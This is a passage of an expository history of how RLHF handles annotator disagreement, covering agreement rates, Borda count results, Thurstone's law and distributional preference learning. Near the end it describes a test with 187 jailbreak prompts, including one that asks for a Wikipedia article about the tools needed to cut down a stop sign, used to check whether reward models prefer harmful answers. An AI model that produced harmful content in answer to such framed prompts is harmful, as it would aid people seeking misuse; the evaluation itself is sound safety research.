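The 84% and 82% come from fitting the first two rows, so only the last two rows test the idea, and the reported rates come from partly different comparisons. More importantly, the expected rates would be almost identical if nobody made mistakes and about 83% of people honestly preferred one summary in each pair while the rest honestly preferred the other. A developer therefore can't tell from agreement rates whether annotators are making mistakes or honestly disagreeing.

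Researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. The higher agreement after discussion also gives some support to the error explanation, since many of the disagreements were probably oversights that a colleague could point out. But discussion can also make people adopt a shared convention, much as detailed guidelines did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

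The team did not think this approach would work everywhere. It wrote that researchers' labels were probably the wrong gold standard where people might disagree about how a model should behave, and that in such cases developers should hire annotators from the groups the technology affects.

### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

InstructGPT applied RLHF to a model that users could ask about anything. Ouyang and colleagues still screened annotators partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, using a soft cutoff of 75% on comparisons and on flagging sensitive text. They also wanted annotators who understood what different groups find offensive. For legal reasons they could not hire by demographics, so they asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text.

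The screening does not seem to have made annotators agree more. Screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired through the same companies without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices in the unseen group, compared with 72.4% for annotators in the training groups.

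This small drop is good evidence that the reward models had not merely memorized particular annotators' tastes. It is weaker evidence about the wider public, because all five groups came from the same hired pool. In a voluntary survey with 19 respondents, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning their model to their annotators, to themselves because they wrote the instructions, and to the OpenAI customers whose prompts they used. The customers were a narrow group, because the waiting list for access had started with OpenAI employees, which tilted it toward the company's own networks. The researchers considered it impossible to satisfy everyone's preferences at once. They proposed models that could adapt to the preferences of particular groups, and suggested giving extra weight to annotators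 from a minority group when a text mainly affects that group. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein built a hate speech system on a similar principle in 2023.

Ouyang and colleagues were also in contact with annotator disagreement researchers by March 2022. They thank Paul Röttger and Bertie Vidgen, who had recently distinguished descriptive from prescriptive annotation, for discussions and feedback. However, they do not cite the paper that drew this distinction, and the discussions may have been about toxic text, since both men also worked on detecting hate speech. The acknowledgment therefore does not show that ideas passed between the two fields.

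### Letting annotators decide what is helpful

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how annotators were mostly left to decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. In some conversations they picked the more helpful and honest response, and in others they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful one.

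Bai and colleagues chose annotators who wrote well and held interesting conversations, rather than selecting them by agreement. They guessed that these people would also have good judgment, and hoped that a varied group would make up for less checking. But when they reviewed their Mechanical Turk annotators, they found that about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data.

Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. This figure does not measure how often annotators agreed with each other. Bai and colleagues called it poor compared with OpenAI's results, but OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had trained and selected its annotators for agreement.

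Bai and colleagues' interface also recorded how strongly an annotator preferred a response. They dropped comparisons with the weakest level of preference and gave all the others equal weight. If several annotators had judged each comparison, the strength ratings could have helped distinguish a population that leans mildly toward one answer from one that is sharply divided. But each comparison had only one annotator, and the reward model did not receive the ratings, so it could not learn the difference.

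When Bai and colleagues trained the reward model only on helpfulness, the difference between two responses' scores still predicted very well how often annotators chose one over the other, as expected under the Bradley-Terry formula. They noted that the scores would predict users' preferences only if the annotators represented those users. They deliberately left open who should decide how a deployed model behaves, and suggested that an independent organization, answerable to more of society, could create a shared preference dataset.

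### Disagreement about priorities

Some disagreement in these datasets came from asking people to combine several qualities into one choice. Two annotators may agree that response A is more helpful and response B is safer, but choose differently because one cares more about safety. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared a single overall question with separate questions about helpfulness and safety. Agreement between annotators was 61.65% on the overall question, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety.

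Asking annotators about each quality separately removes one kind of hidden context, the weight each person gives to each quality, but it doesn't settle what the weights should be. In Safe RLHF, the developers set the balance during training, replacing the annotators' inconsistent choices with one they made for everybody.

The agreement rates from these projects are not directly comparable, because the tasks and the people differed:

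| Project | Usual number of judges per comparison | Between annotators (%) | Between annotators and researchers (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | One | 72 | 73 on average, 77 on one subset |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | One | 72.6 | – |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 | One | – | 63 |
| Safe RLHF, one overall question, 2023 | – | 61.65 | – |

### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether a developer should worry about a 72% agreement rate depends on what the annotators are for. The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles:

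- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. If an annotator gets one wrong, the designers can simply overrule the answer.
- **Evidence.** Annotators know something that the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or it may be what their community thinks.
- **Authority.** Annotators have a right to help decide, as a representative sample of the public. Their answers count because of who they are, and the designers have agreed to accept them.

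Under extension, the only target is the designers' opinion, and disagreement is noise around it. Coyne puts both OpenAI projects in this category. The case for majority voting is also fairly strong when annotators supply evidence about a fact. If each annotator is right more than half the time and they err independently, a larger group's majority is more likely to be right. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, and Dawid and Skene's method depends on similar reasoning.

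When annotators supply evidence about a community's opinions, the developer needs to record how those opinions are divided. If 60% of people consider an answer offensive and 40% don't, recording only "offensive" misrepresents the community. High agreement is also not a sign of good data in this role. When annotators have authority over the decision, the developer also needs a fair rule for turning divided opinions into a decision. Coyne gives the example of jury learning, in which the user decides who sits on the jury.

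Coyne classifies Anthropic's project as evidence, which makes its treatment of disagreement harder to defend than OpenAI's, at least if the evidence was about what people find helpful. Bai and colleagues could reply that they were testing a training method and did not claim to measure public opinion. OpenAI's approach is more consistent, but it means accepting that the chatbot reflects the company's views. Coyne warns against developers who advertise their use of the public's judgment while keeping control, because they may appear to share responsibility that is still theirs.

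Real projects did not fit neatly into the categories. InstructGPT's instructions asked for answers that were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not make clear whether annotators should apply OpenAI's standards, their own or the public's. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain low agreement rates. Röttger and colleagues had criticized NLP datasets for much the same reason, and their prescriptive annotation is essentially what extension requires.

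### Several people and one robot

Some AI safety researchers had meanwhile started from the case that RLHF's theory left out. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) took it up in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, in the same year that Critch and Krueger's research agenda listed service to several people at once as a safety problem. A principal is someone on whose behalf the robot acts. In the game, each of $N$ people has a payoff function $u_i$ that the robot does not know. The people act first, which reveals something about what they want, and the robot then chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

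$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i(a)$$

With several principals, people can gain by misleading the robot. Suppose a robot is planning a day out for Ana and Ben, who value the options as follows:

| | Museum | Park | Beach |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 11 | 8 |

If both are honest, the robot picks the museum. Ana prefers the park, so she acts as if the museum were worth 0 to her, which lowers the museum's total to 7 and makes the park win. If Ben expects this and acts as if the park were worth 0 to him, the totals become 7 for the museum, 6 for the park and 8 for the beach. The robot then picks the beach, which both of them like less than the museum.

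A better voting rule can't fully remove the problem. Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies to any procedure that chooses among three or more outcomes without using chance. Unless one person dictates the result, someone's best move will sometimes depend on what the others do, so the procedure can't guarantee that honesty is always best.

Fickinger and colleagues discourage pretending by making people live with their own choices first. Suppose that by acting against her real tastes, Ana loses 2 points on each day she plans for herself but gains 1 point on each day the robot later plans for the group. If she plans five days, she loses 10 points, so pretending benefits her only if the robot plans more than ten days. In a follow-up paper from the same year, they proved that honesty is everyone's best strategy when people earn a large enough share of their total payoff through their own actions. This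 avoids Gibbard's theorem because each person now cares about their own work as well as the group's outcome.

The remedy does not carry over well to RLHF. Annotators who compare chatbot answers don't have to live with the answers they choose, so a misleading choice does them no harm. InstructGPT's annotators probably had little reason to vote strategically about the chatbot's values, but they had a clear reason to guess what the researchers wanted, because they were selected partly on how well they did so. Adding up payoffs also requires a common scale on which one of Ana's points is worth one of Ben's, and comparisons between responses do not provide that scale.

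Still, the work matters for this history because it kept people's preferences separate until an explicit rule combined them, and because it connected reward learning with voting theory three years before the first distributional reward models. Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-wrote both this work and the later *Distributional Preference Learning*.

### Statements that a divided group accepts

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a working system built at DeepMind for people who disagree. Participants wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter language model then drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and the participants rated them.

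The reward model predicted how much each participant would like a statement, using that person's written opinion as an input. The system then combined the predictions with a social welfare function, a rule that turns several people's scores into one. Suppose the predicted scores for four people are 7, 7, 7 and 2 for statement A, and 5, 5, 6 and 5 for statement B. Statement A has the higher average, 5.75 to 5.25, but B ranks higher under a rule that counts only the lowest score, 5 to 2. The developer has to choose which rule to use, and that choice is explicit.

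Participants preferred the system's statements to those of a language model that was only prompted more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinions written by people more than 65% of the time. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left some members' opinions out while generating a statement, those members were more likely to reject it, so the system was not just producing bland text that anyone would accept.

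Before late 2023, this system was the closest that reward modeling came to predicting a distribution of scores. For any statement, it predicted a score for each member of the group, as jury learning did for toxic comments. But it predicted only one number per person, and it needed a written opinion from every member. A distributional reward model has to infer the spread of opinion without knowing who is judging.

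### One reward function for a diverse society

In July 2023, safety researchers Casper, Davies and colleagues divided RLHF's problems into those that better engineering could solve and more fundamental ones. Their paper, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counted the attempt to represent a diverse society with one reward function as fundamental.

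They cited agreement rates of 63% to 77% in the OpenAI and Anthropic projects, and argued that the usual formula treats all this disagreement as noise. If people want different things, the formula misrepresents how the data arose, and collecting more comparisons will not correct it. The majority's preferences may then override those of smaller groups.

The diagnosis is convincing, but "fundamental" is probably too strong if RLHF includes reward models that take in more information or output more than a single score. Bakker and colleagues had already given a reward model information about each person. A few months after the survey, Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced the single score with a distribution and proved that ordinary preference learning implicitly follows a voting rule called Borda count.

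The survey is also among the clearest links between the two fields before the first distributional reward models. Its complaint about noise cites Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé's work on choosing which items need several labels, and its warning about the danger to smaller groups cites *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*. Siththaranjan and Hadfield-Menell were among the survey's more than 30 authors. The citations don't establish which authors had read the NLP papers, but the ideas were available to them.

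### Collecting several judgments now

Developers generally collected one judgment per comparison when labels were scarce and they were still finding out whether RLHF worked. Later datasets, such as HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, both from 2024, kept several people's judgments of the same responses. But Coyne found in 2026 that few preference datasets were suitably diverse or representative, mainly because annotation is expensive and projects rely on crowdworkers. Developers can also have a language model make the comparisons, which is much cheaper.

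Researchers now also collect several human judgments to check such AI judges. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 people assessed 900 responses, and each response received 5.2 assessments on average. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the average human score (coefficient 0.58) better than individual people agreed with the average of the others (0.32). An AI judge that predicts the average well can be useful, but this comparison does not test whether it can predict the judgments of people who differ from the average.

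## The hidden-context result and distributional preference learning, December 2023

In July 2023, Casper and colleagues objected that RLHF treats all disagreement as noise. That December, Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when people disagree for reasons missing from a reward model's inputs, the model learns to rank responses by Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule. They also proposed reward models that output a distribution of scores, a method they call distributional preference learning (DPL). An early version of the work, *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, appeared as a workshop poster at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

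### Utility with a missing input

An ordinary reward model assumes that each response $a$ has one utility $u(a)$, a number for how good it is. Siththaranjan and colleagues write $u(a, z)$ instead, where $z$ is the hidden context. Every comparison has its own value of $z$, drawn from some distribution. The annotator picks the response with the higher utility for that $z$, or picks at random if the two are equal. The reward model never receives $z$, so even unlimited data on two responses would reveal only how often one beats the other:

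$$p(a,b) = P_z\big(u(a,z) > u(b,z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P_z\big(u(a,z) = u(b,z)\big)$$

They list four sources of hidden context:

1. Annotators know something that the data leaves out. Their preferences might depend on the month, for example, in a dataset without dates.
2. Developers merge comparisons made for different purposes, such as one set about helpfulness and another about harmlessness.
3. Annotators want different things, and the data doesn't identify them.
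4. People judge noisily or irrationally. Here $z$ is the random error in someone's impression of each response.

This makes the theory very general, but it also means the theory represents a minority's real need and a tired annotator's mistake in the same way. Dawid and Skene's error tables had the same limitation.

According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), if annotators pay closer attention to some comparisons than to others, Bradley-Terry training can reverse the true ranking as well as blur the scores. Choice frequencies alone also cannot separate the quality of a response from the attention annotators gave it.

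### Why Bradley-Terry training counts wins

In an election, Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. The version for reward models is the average share of comparisons that a response wins:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses, and a response counts as beating itself half the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training scores one response above another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

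The proof starts from the fact that at the minimum of the loss, a small change to any score no longer helps. For response $a$ with score $r_a$, this first-order condition is

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \big[\sigma(r_a - r_c) - p(a,c)\big] = 0$$

The first term is the predicted probability that $a$ beats $c$, and the second is the real share. Training therefore matches each response's total predicted wins to its total real wins, though the predictions for individual pairs may be wrong. If $a$ has a higher score than $b$, then $a$ has a better predicted chance than $b$ against every other response, and a better than even chance against $b$ itself. So $a$ has more predicted wins in total, and therefore more real wins. Equal scores imply equal totals, so the rankings by score and by real wins are the same. The result still holds if training includes the usual penalty on large scores.

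An example from the paper's appendix shows how odd the outcome can be. Of the annotators, 60% value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Response B is worth 3 to 90% of them and 1 to the rest, and response C is worth 2 to everyone. Solving the first-order condition gives scores of about 1.03 for A, 1.17 for B and 0 for C, which imply these win rates:

| Comparison | Real share (%) | Share implied by the scores (%) |
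|---|---:|---:|
| A beats B | 60 | 46 |
| A beats C | 60 | 74 |
| B beats C | 90 | 76 |

A wins 1.2 of its two comparisons on average in both columns, and B wins 1.3. B therefore gets the top score, although most annotators prefer A to B and A's average utility is 6, more than twice B's 2.8.

B leads only because the data includes C. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40 and score higher. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this sensitivity to the other options is a particular problem for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer. If the data contained ten paraphrases of C, B would gain even more because it beats C so reliably, which means a score can depend on how often the model happened to produce similar answers.

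Merging the votes before training changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues note that if a developer replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, training follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A would then come first, since it beats both rivals. For NLP researchers, the choice between gold labels and separate votes was mainly about how much information to keep, but in RLHF it also affects which response wins.

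The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models compute all their scores with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues (2024) that a reward model restricted in this way can score a response below one that every annotator likes less. Borda count always gives the higher score to a response that every annotator prefers. It is therefore best to think of reward models as approximating Borda count.

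### An old result in a new setting

Most of the mathematics already existed. Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, showed that Borda count and Bradley-Terry training both find the best ranking under the same condition. That condition can hold even when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues credit them with exploring similar results but note that they did not consider hidden context.

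Halpern and colleagues trace the key step, matching predicted to real wins, to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. A 2009 paper by Anderson and colleagues stated nearly the same theorem. Siththaranjan and colleagues added the connection to RLHF. The theorem describes the ranking that training on annotators' pooled votes produces, even when the annotators want different things and their votes do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. This part of the work clearly comes from voting theory and the statistics of paired comparisons.

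### The college grant

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often.

Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes and lose 1 point of utility from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. The average utility of including it is

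$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = +1.2$$

so including it is better on average. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, and the reward model gives that version a score 1.39 points higher. If the low-income students gained 10,000 points instead of 10, the votes and the scores would stay exactly the same.

A second formula in the paper shows that Borda count equals the average of each person's percentile ranking of a response. It therefore reflects where the response stands in each person's ranking, but not how much the person prefers it to the others. A student who badly needs the grant can do no more than rank it first. This limit can also be an advantage, because a rule that adds up utilities would cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be quite dangerous.

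Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favoring compromises, because a response that most people find acceptable wins many comparisons. This is at most a tendency, since with only two options, as in the grant example, Borda count is the same as majority rule.

### The same 60/40 vote

A single score also hides whether a compromise is needed, because mild leanings and opposed camps can produce the same score gap. Suppose 60% of people value response A at 10 and response B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. Bradley-Terry training scores A about 0.41 points above B. It would produce the same gap if everyone were nearly indifferent and passing moods led each person to pick A 60% of the time.

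For the nearly indifferent population, either response is acceptable. For the divided one, a response C that everyone values at 7 would be better than A, whose average is 6, and nobody would hate it. Borda count still ranks A first, because A beats B and C 60% of the time each, for a total of 1.2 wins, while C beats A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, for a total of 1.0.

Asking each annotator to make the same comparison twice would help distinguish the two populations. The divided annotators would always repeat their answer. If moods change between the two occasions, the nearly indifferent annotators would repeat theirs only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

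### When scores match average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training does rank responses by average utility when hidden context only adds random noise to each response's average. The noise must be independent and drawn from the same distribution for every response, and it must meet a mild technical condition, which bell-shaped noise satisfies. A response with a higher average then beats every rival at least as often as one with a lower average does, so it also has a higher Borda count.

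The grant example violates this condition because only one of the options divides people. The condition probably holds reasonably well for differences in quality that everyone cares about, such as whether a summary is accurate. It is least likely to hold for controversial responses, where a developer would most want to know how people differ.

No cleverer training method can fully solve the problem with comparisons alone. The paper's proof needs only two responses. Response A is worth 0 to everyone, and the value of B depends on the population:

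| | Half of people value B at | The other half value B at | Average for B | Share who choose B (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Population 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50 |
| Population 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50 |

The comparisons look the same in both populations, so any method must rank the responses the same way in both. But B is better on average in population 1 and worse in population 2, so its ranking must be wrong in at least one of them.

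This proof assumes that people always choose the option they value more. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to people whose choices become more consistent as the difference in value between the options grows, as in the Bradley-Terry model. It concludes that a method can't learn the ranking by average utility without some information about the annotators.

Often the missing information is which judgments came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of people in the population and their proportions. The time someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines how many repeated comparisons each user would have to make, and reports that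 these can be hard to get even in large datasets. One dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three per user.

Gölz and colleagues (2025), whose work Halpern and colleagues summarize, studied how much value a wrong ranking can lose in the worst case, when utilities lie between 0 and 1 and each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model. Let $\eta$ measure how consistently people choose what they value more. For large $\eta$, the best response can be worth about $\eta$ times as much to people on average as the one with the highest learned score, or possibly more. But no method with one comparison per annotator can guarantee a ratio below about $\eta/2$, so much of the worst-case loss comes from the data rather than from Bradley-Terry training. Typical losses could be far smaller.

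### Reasons to misreport

Because reward models approximately follow Borda count, they also inherit its weakness to dishonest votes. Suppose five annotators compare a detailed, a brief and a joking answer. Three of them like the detailed answer best, then the brief one, then the joke. The other two like the brief answer best, then the joke, then the detailed one. The table gives each answer's wins if all five compare every pair:

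| | Detailed | Brief | Joking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Two of the first three claim to prefer the joke to the brief answer | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The brief answer wins if all the annotators vote honestly, but two of them can make their own favorite win by pretending to like the joke more than they do.

Paid annotators may not care enough about a chatbot's behavior to misreport their preferences in order to influence it. But a few who did could have a lot of influence, especially where a small group supplies most of the data, as happened with Anthropic's annotators on Mechanical Turk.

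Methods that treat groups separately don't remove the incentive to misreport preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines MaxMin-RLHF, which selects the behavior that is best for whoever is worst off. In its example, the first response is worth 0.5 to both annotators, while the second is worth 0.75 to one and 0.375 to the other. If both are honest, the method picks the first response because its lowest value is higher. But if the annotator who prefers the second response pretends that the first is worthless, the method picks the second, and that annotator gains 0.25.

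Developers could choose another voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the share of votes for each pair of responses, then applying a rule to those shares. This would work for Borda count and the Copeland rule, but not for a rule that counts first choices. Suppose two annotators rank three answers in opposite orders. Every pair then splits one to one, whichever answer is in the middle, so developers can't tell from the shares which two answers the annotators ranked first.

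### A distribution for each response

Distributional preference learning (DPL) still trains on comparisons but changes what the reward model outputs. For each response, the model estimates how utility varies with the hidden context. The spread in utility is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty, not uncertainty from gaps in the training data.

The simpler version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, which define a normal distribution, or bell curve. If an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

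$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a random draw from $a$'s distribution exceeds one from $b$'s.

Suppose $a$'s mean is 1 point higher than $b$'s and both standard deviations are 0.5. The model then predicts a 92% chance that the annotator picks $a$. The loss is 0.08 if the annotator picks $a$ and 2.54 if the annotator picks $b$. If $s_a$ rises to 3, the chance drops to 63%, and the losses become 0.46 and 0.99. A wider distribution lowers the loss for surprising choices but raises it for expected ones.

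For a single pair, the model could get the same effect by moving the means closer together. The spread becomes useful when the model has to fit several comparisons at once. Suppose a good answer almost always beats a poor one, while a divisive answer beats the poor one 63% of the time and loses to the good one 63% of the time. Single scores that match the two 63% results would imply that the good answer beats the poor one only about 74% of the time. The normal model can fit all three results by giving the good and poor answers narrow distributions and the divisive answer a wide one. However, comparisons don't always determine the variances.

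### Thurstone's law

The formula behind the normal version of DPL dates from 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, was a psychologist at the University of Chicago who wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting. When someone judges the same specimen repeatedly, their impression of it varies. Thurstone treated these impressions as a bell curve with its own center and spread, and an ambiguous specimen as one with a wide spread. The law is

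$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the centers for two specimens, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the spreads, and $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions. The value $x_{12}$ is the number for which $\Phi(x_{12})$ equals the share of judgments that favor specimen 1.

Setting $r$ to zero, which Thurstone called Case III, and dividing by the square root gives the expression inside DPL's loss. DPL trains a language model to supply the center and spread for any response, including new ones, while Thurstone solved equations for a fixed set of specimens. In the simpler Case V, all the spreads are equal, much as in the Bradley-Terry model. Thurstone advised against assuming equal spreads without testing, but ordinary reward models make that untested assumption for every response.

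Thurstone also identified two assumptions that matter for DPL:

- Impressions may be correlated. A judge in a generous mood may rate both specimens highly. DPL's loss treats the two draws as independent, although the same annotator judges both responses. If annotators vary widely in how generous they are but all think A is slightly better than B, every vote goes to A, and the comparisons contain no trace of that variation.
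- A bell curve may not fit a group. Thurstone considered it a safe assumption unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Annotators who disagree about values may be split in just this way, with one camp at each end and hardly anyone in the middle.

Siththaranjan and colleagues mention Thurstone's model only as an example of noisy decision-making, their fourth source of hidden context. They do not present it as the origin of DPL. The shared formula shows that psychologists had long ago thought of assigning each item a distribution, but it does not show where Siththaranjan and colleagues got the idea.

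### Ten possible scores

The second version of DPL can represent a split group. This categorical model assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, so it can put weight at both ends and little in between. If an annotator prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is the negative logarithm of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} P(u_i \mid a)\, P(u_j \mid b) \times \begin{cases} 1 & u_i > u_j \\ 1/2 & u_i = u_j \\ 0 & u_i < u_j \end{cases}$$

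where $u_1$ to $u_{10}$ are the possible scores. This again is the probability that a draw for $a$ beats a draw for $b$. For example, if $a$ is equally likely to score 0 or 1 and $b$ is equally likely to score 1/3 or 1, then $a$ scores higher a quarter of the time and ties another quarter, for a probability of 0.375.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also gave this model a small bonus for spreading out its probabilities, to keep training stable. Some of the spread in its predictions may therefore come from that bonus rather than from hidden context.

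### Measuring hidden context

DPL also allows a developer to estimate how much hidden context affects a whole dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a version of $r^2$, the share of variance that a statistical model explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance within each distribution}}$$

If the mean scores of different responses have a variance of 4 and the scores for a single response have a variance of 1 on average, $r^2$ is 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is the share of the variance attributed to hidden context.

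The first test of distributional preference learning (DPL) used synthetic data with known utilities. Each option was a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility was $a$. From 0.8 up, its utility was either $2a$ or 0 with equal probability, so the average was still $a$ and the option with the highest average utility was 1.

Ordinary preference learning gave its highest score to options worth just under 0.8, as the theorem predicts. The Borda count rises to 0.9 as an option's value approaches 0.8, then drops to 0.45. Even the best option has a Borda count of only 0.55, the same as an option worth 0.45. Distributional preference learning correctly gave the options above 0.8 a high variance.

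In the December 9 talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) described detecting hidden context as the method's main use. On this view, high variance is a reason for developers to examine their data more carefully and perhaps record more about how each judgment was made.

### Helpful and harmless labels

The main experiment used HH-RLHF, a dataset of separate helpfulness and harmlessness judgments that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. If a developer merges the two sets without recording whether each judgment was about helpfulness or harmlessness, the labeling objective becomes hidden context.

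At first, this context wasn't very well hidden, because reward models could work out the objective from the prompt. Most conversations in the harmlessness set contained harmful requests, and most in the helpfulness set did not. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data using the opposite objective. When GPT-3.5 labeled with the original objective, it agreed with the human annotators 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had.

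They then trained reward models based on Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. The table gives $r^2$ for each version of DPL:

| Training labels | Normal model | Categorical model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions had their lowest $r^2$ on the combined data, where the hidden objective added disagreement. But the number is hard to interpret alone, because 0.53 was the normal model's value for two mixed objectives and also the categorical model's value for a single objective. A developer needs a comparison from the same type of model, which may not be available for a real dataset with unknown hidden context.

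### Scoring the worst case

The other test concerned jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Many work by putting helpfulness in conflict with harmlessness. One prompt in the paper asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Siththaranjan and colleagues took 187 jailbreak prompts that had drawn a harmful answer from one chatbot, ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, and a safe answer from the other. They measured how often each reward model scored the harmful answer higher.

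DPL also allowed cautious scoring, which uses the 1st percentile of an answer's score distribution instead of its mean. For a normal distribution, this is about 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. If a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, its cautious score is about −1.5. A safe answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores about −0.2, so it ranks higher.

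The last column below gives how often each model chose the more helpful answer on ordinary prompts:

| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer (%) | Helpfulness accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4 | 72.6 |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7 | 49.5 |
| Single score | Both | 25.1 | 68.2 |
| Normal, mean | Both | 30.5 | 68.4 |
| Normal, 1st percentile | Both | 20.3 | 66.4 |
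| Categorical, mean | Both | 32.1 | 66.2 |
| Categorical, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4 | 66.2 |

The cautious categorical model preferred the harmful answer in 25 pairs (13.4%), compared with 47 (25.1%) for the single-score model, a difference that is probably too large to be chance. Its helpfulness accuracy was two points lower. The normal model preferred the harmful answer in only nine fewer pairs than the single-score model, so its improvement is much less certain.

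The gain came from the cautious scoring. When Siththaranjan and colleagues instead scored answers by the mean of each predicted distribution, both DPL models did worse than the single-score model. However, the categorical model's helpfulness accuracy was already lower before they applied cautious scoring. They tested the reward models only on scoring existing answers and did not use them to train a chatbot.

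Cautious scoring suits harmlessness, where one serious objection may be reason enough to reject an answer. It is harder to justify for ordinary disagreements. If 2% of annotators give an answer the lowest possible score, its 1st-percentile score is also the lowest possible, however much the other 98% like it. A few careless annotators could have the same effect.

Cautious scoring doesn't reliably solve the grant problem either. With the utilities above, the 1st percentile is −1 for including the grant and 0 for leaving it out, so the cautious choice is still to leave it out. But suppose low-income students instead lose 10 points when the chatbot leaves the grant out and are unaffected when it includes it. Their preference is just as strong and they would vote the same way, but leaving the grant out now has a 1st percentile of −10, so the cautious choice is to include it. The result depends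 on each person's zero point, which comparisons do not reveal.

Siththaranjan and colleagues motivated the work partly by the possibility that annotators want different things, but their language-model experiment did not test whether DPL can detect such differences. The hidden context was the labeling objective, not the annotator's identity, and GPT-3.5 supplied half of the labels. Each pair of responses had only one label, so the data did not show whether two people would disagree about it. Later researchers retested DPL on data with several annotators per comparison.

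## Disagreement in preference data, 2024 to 2026

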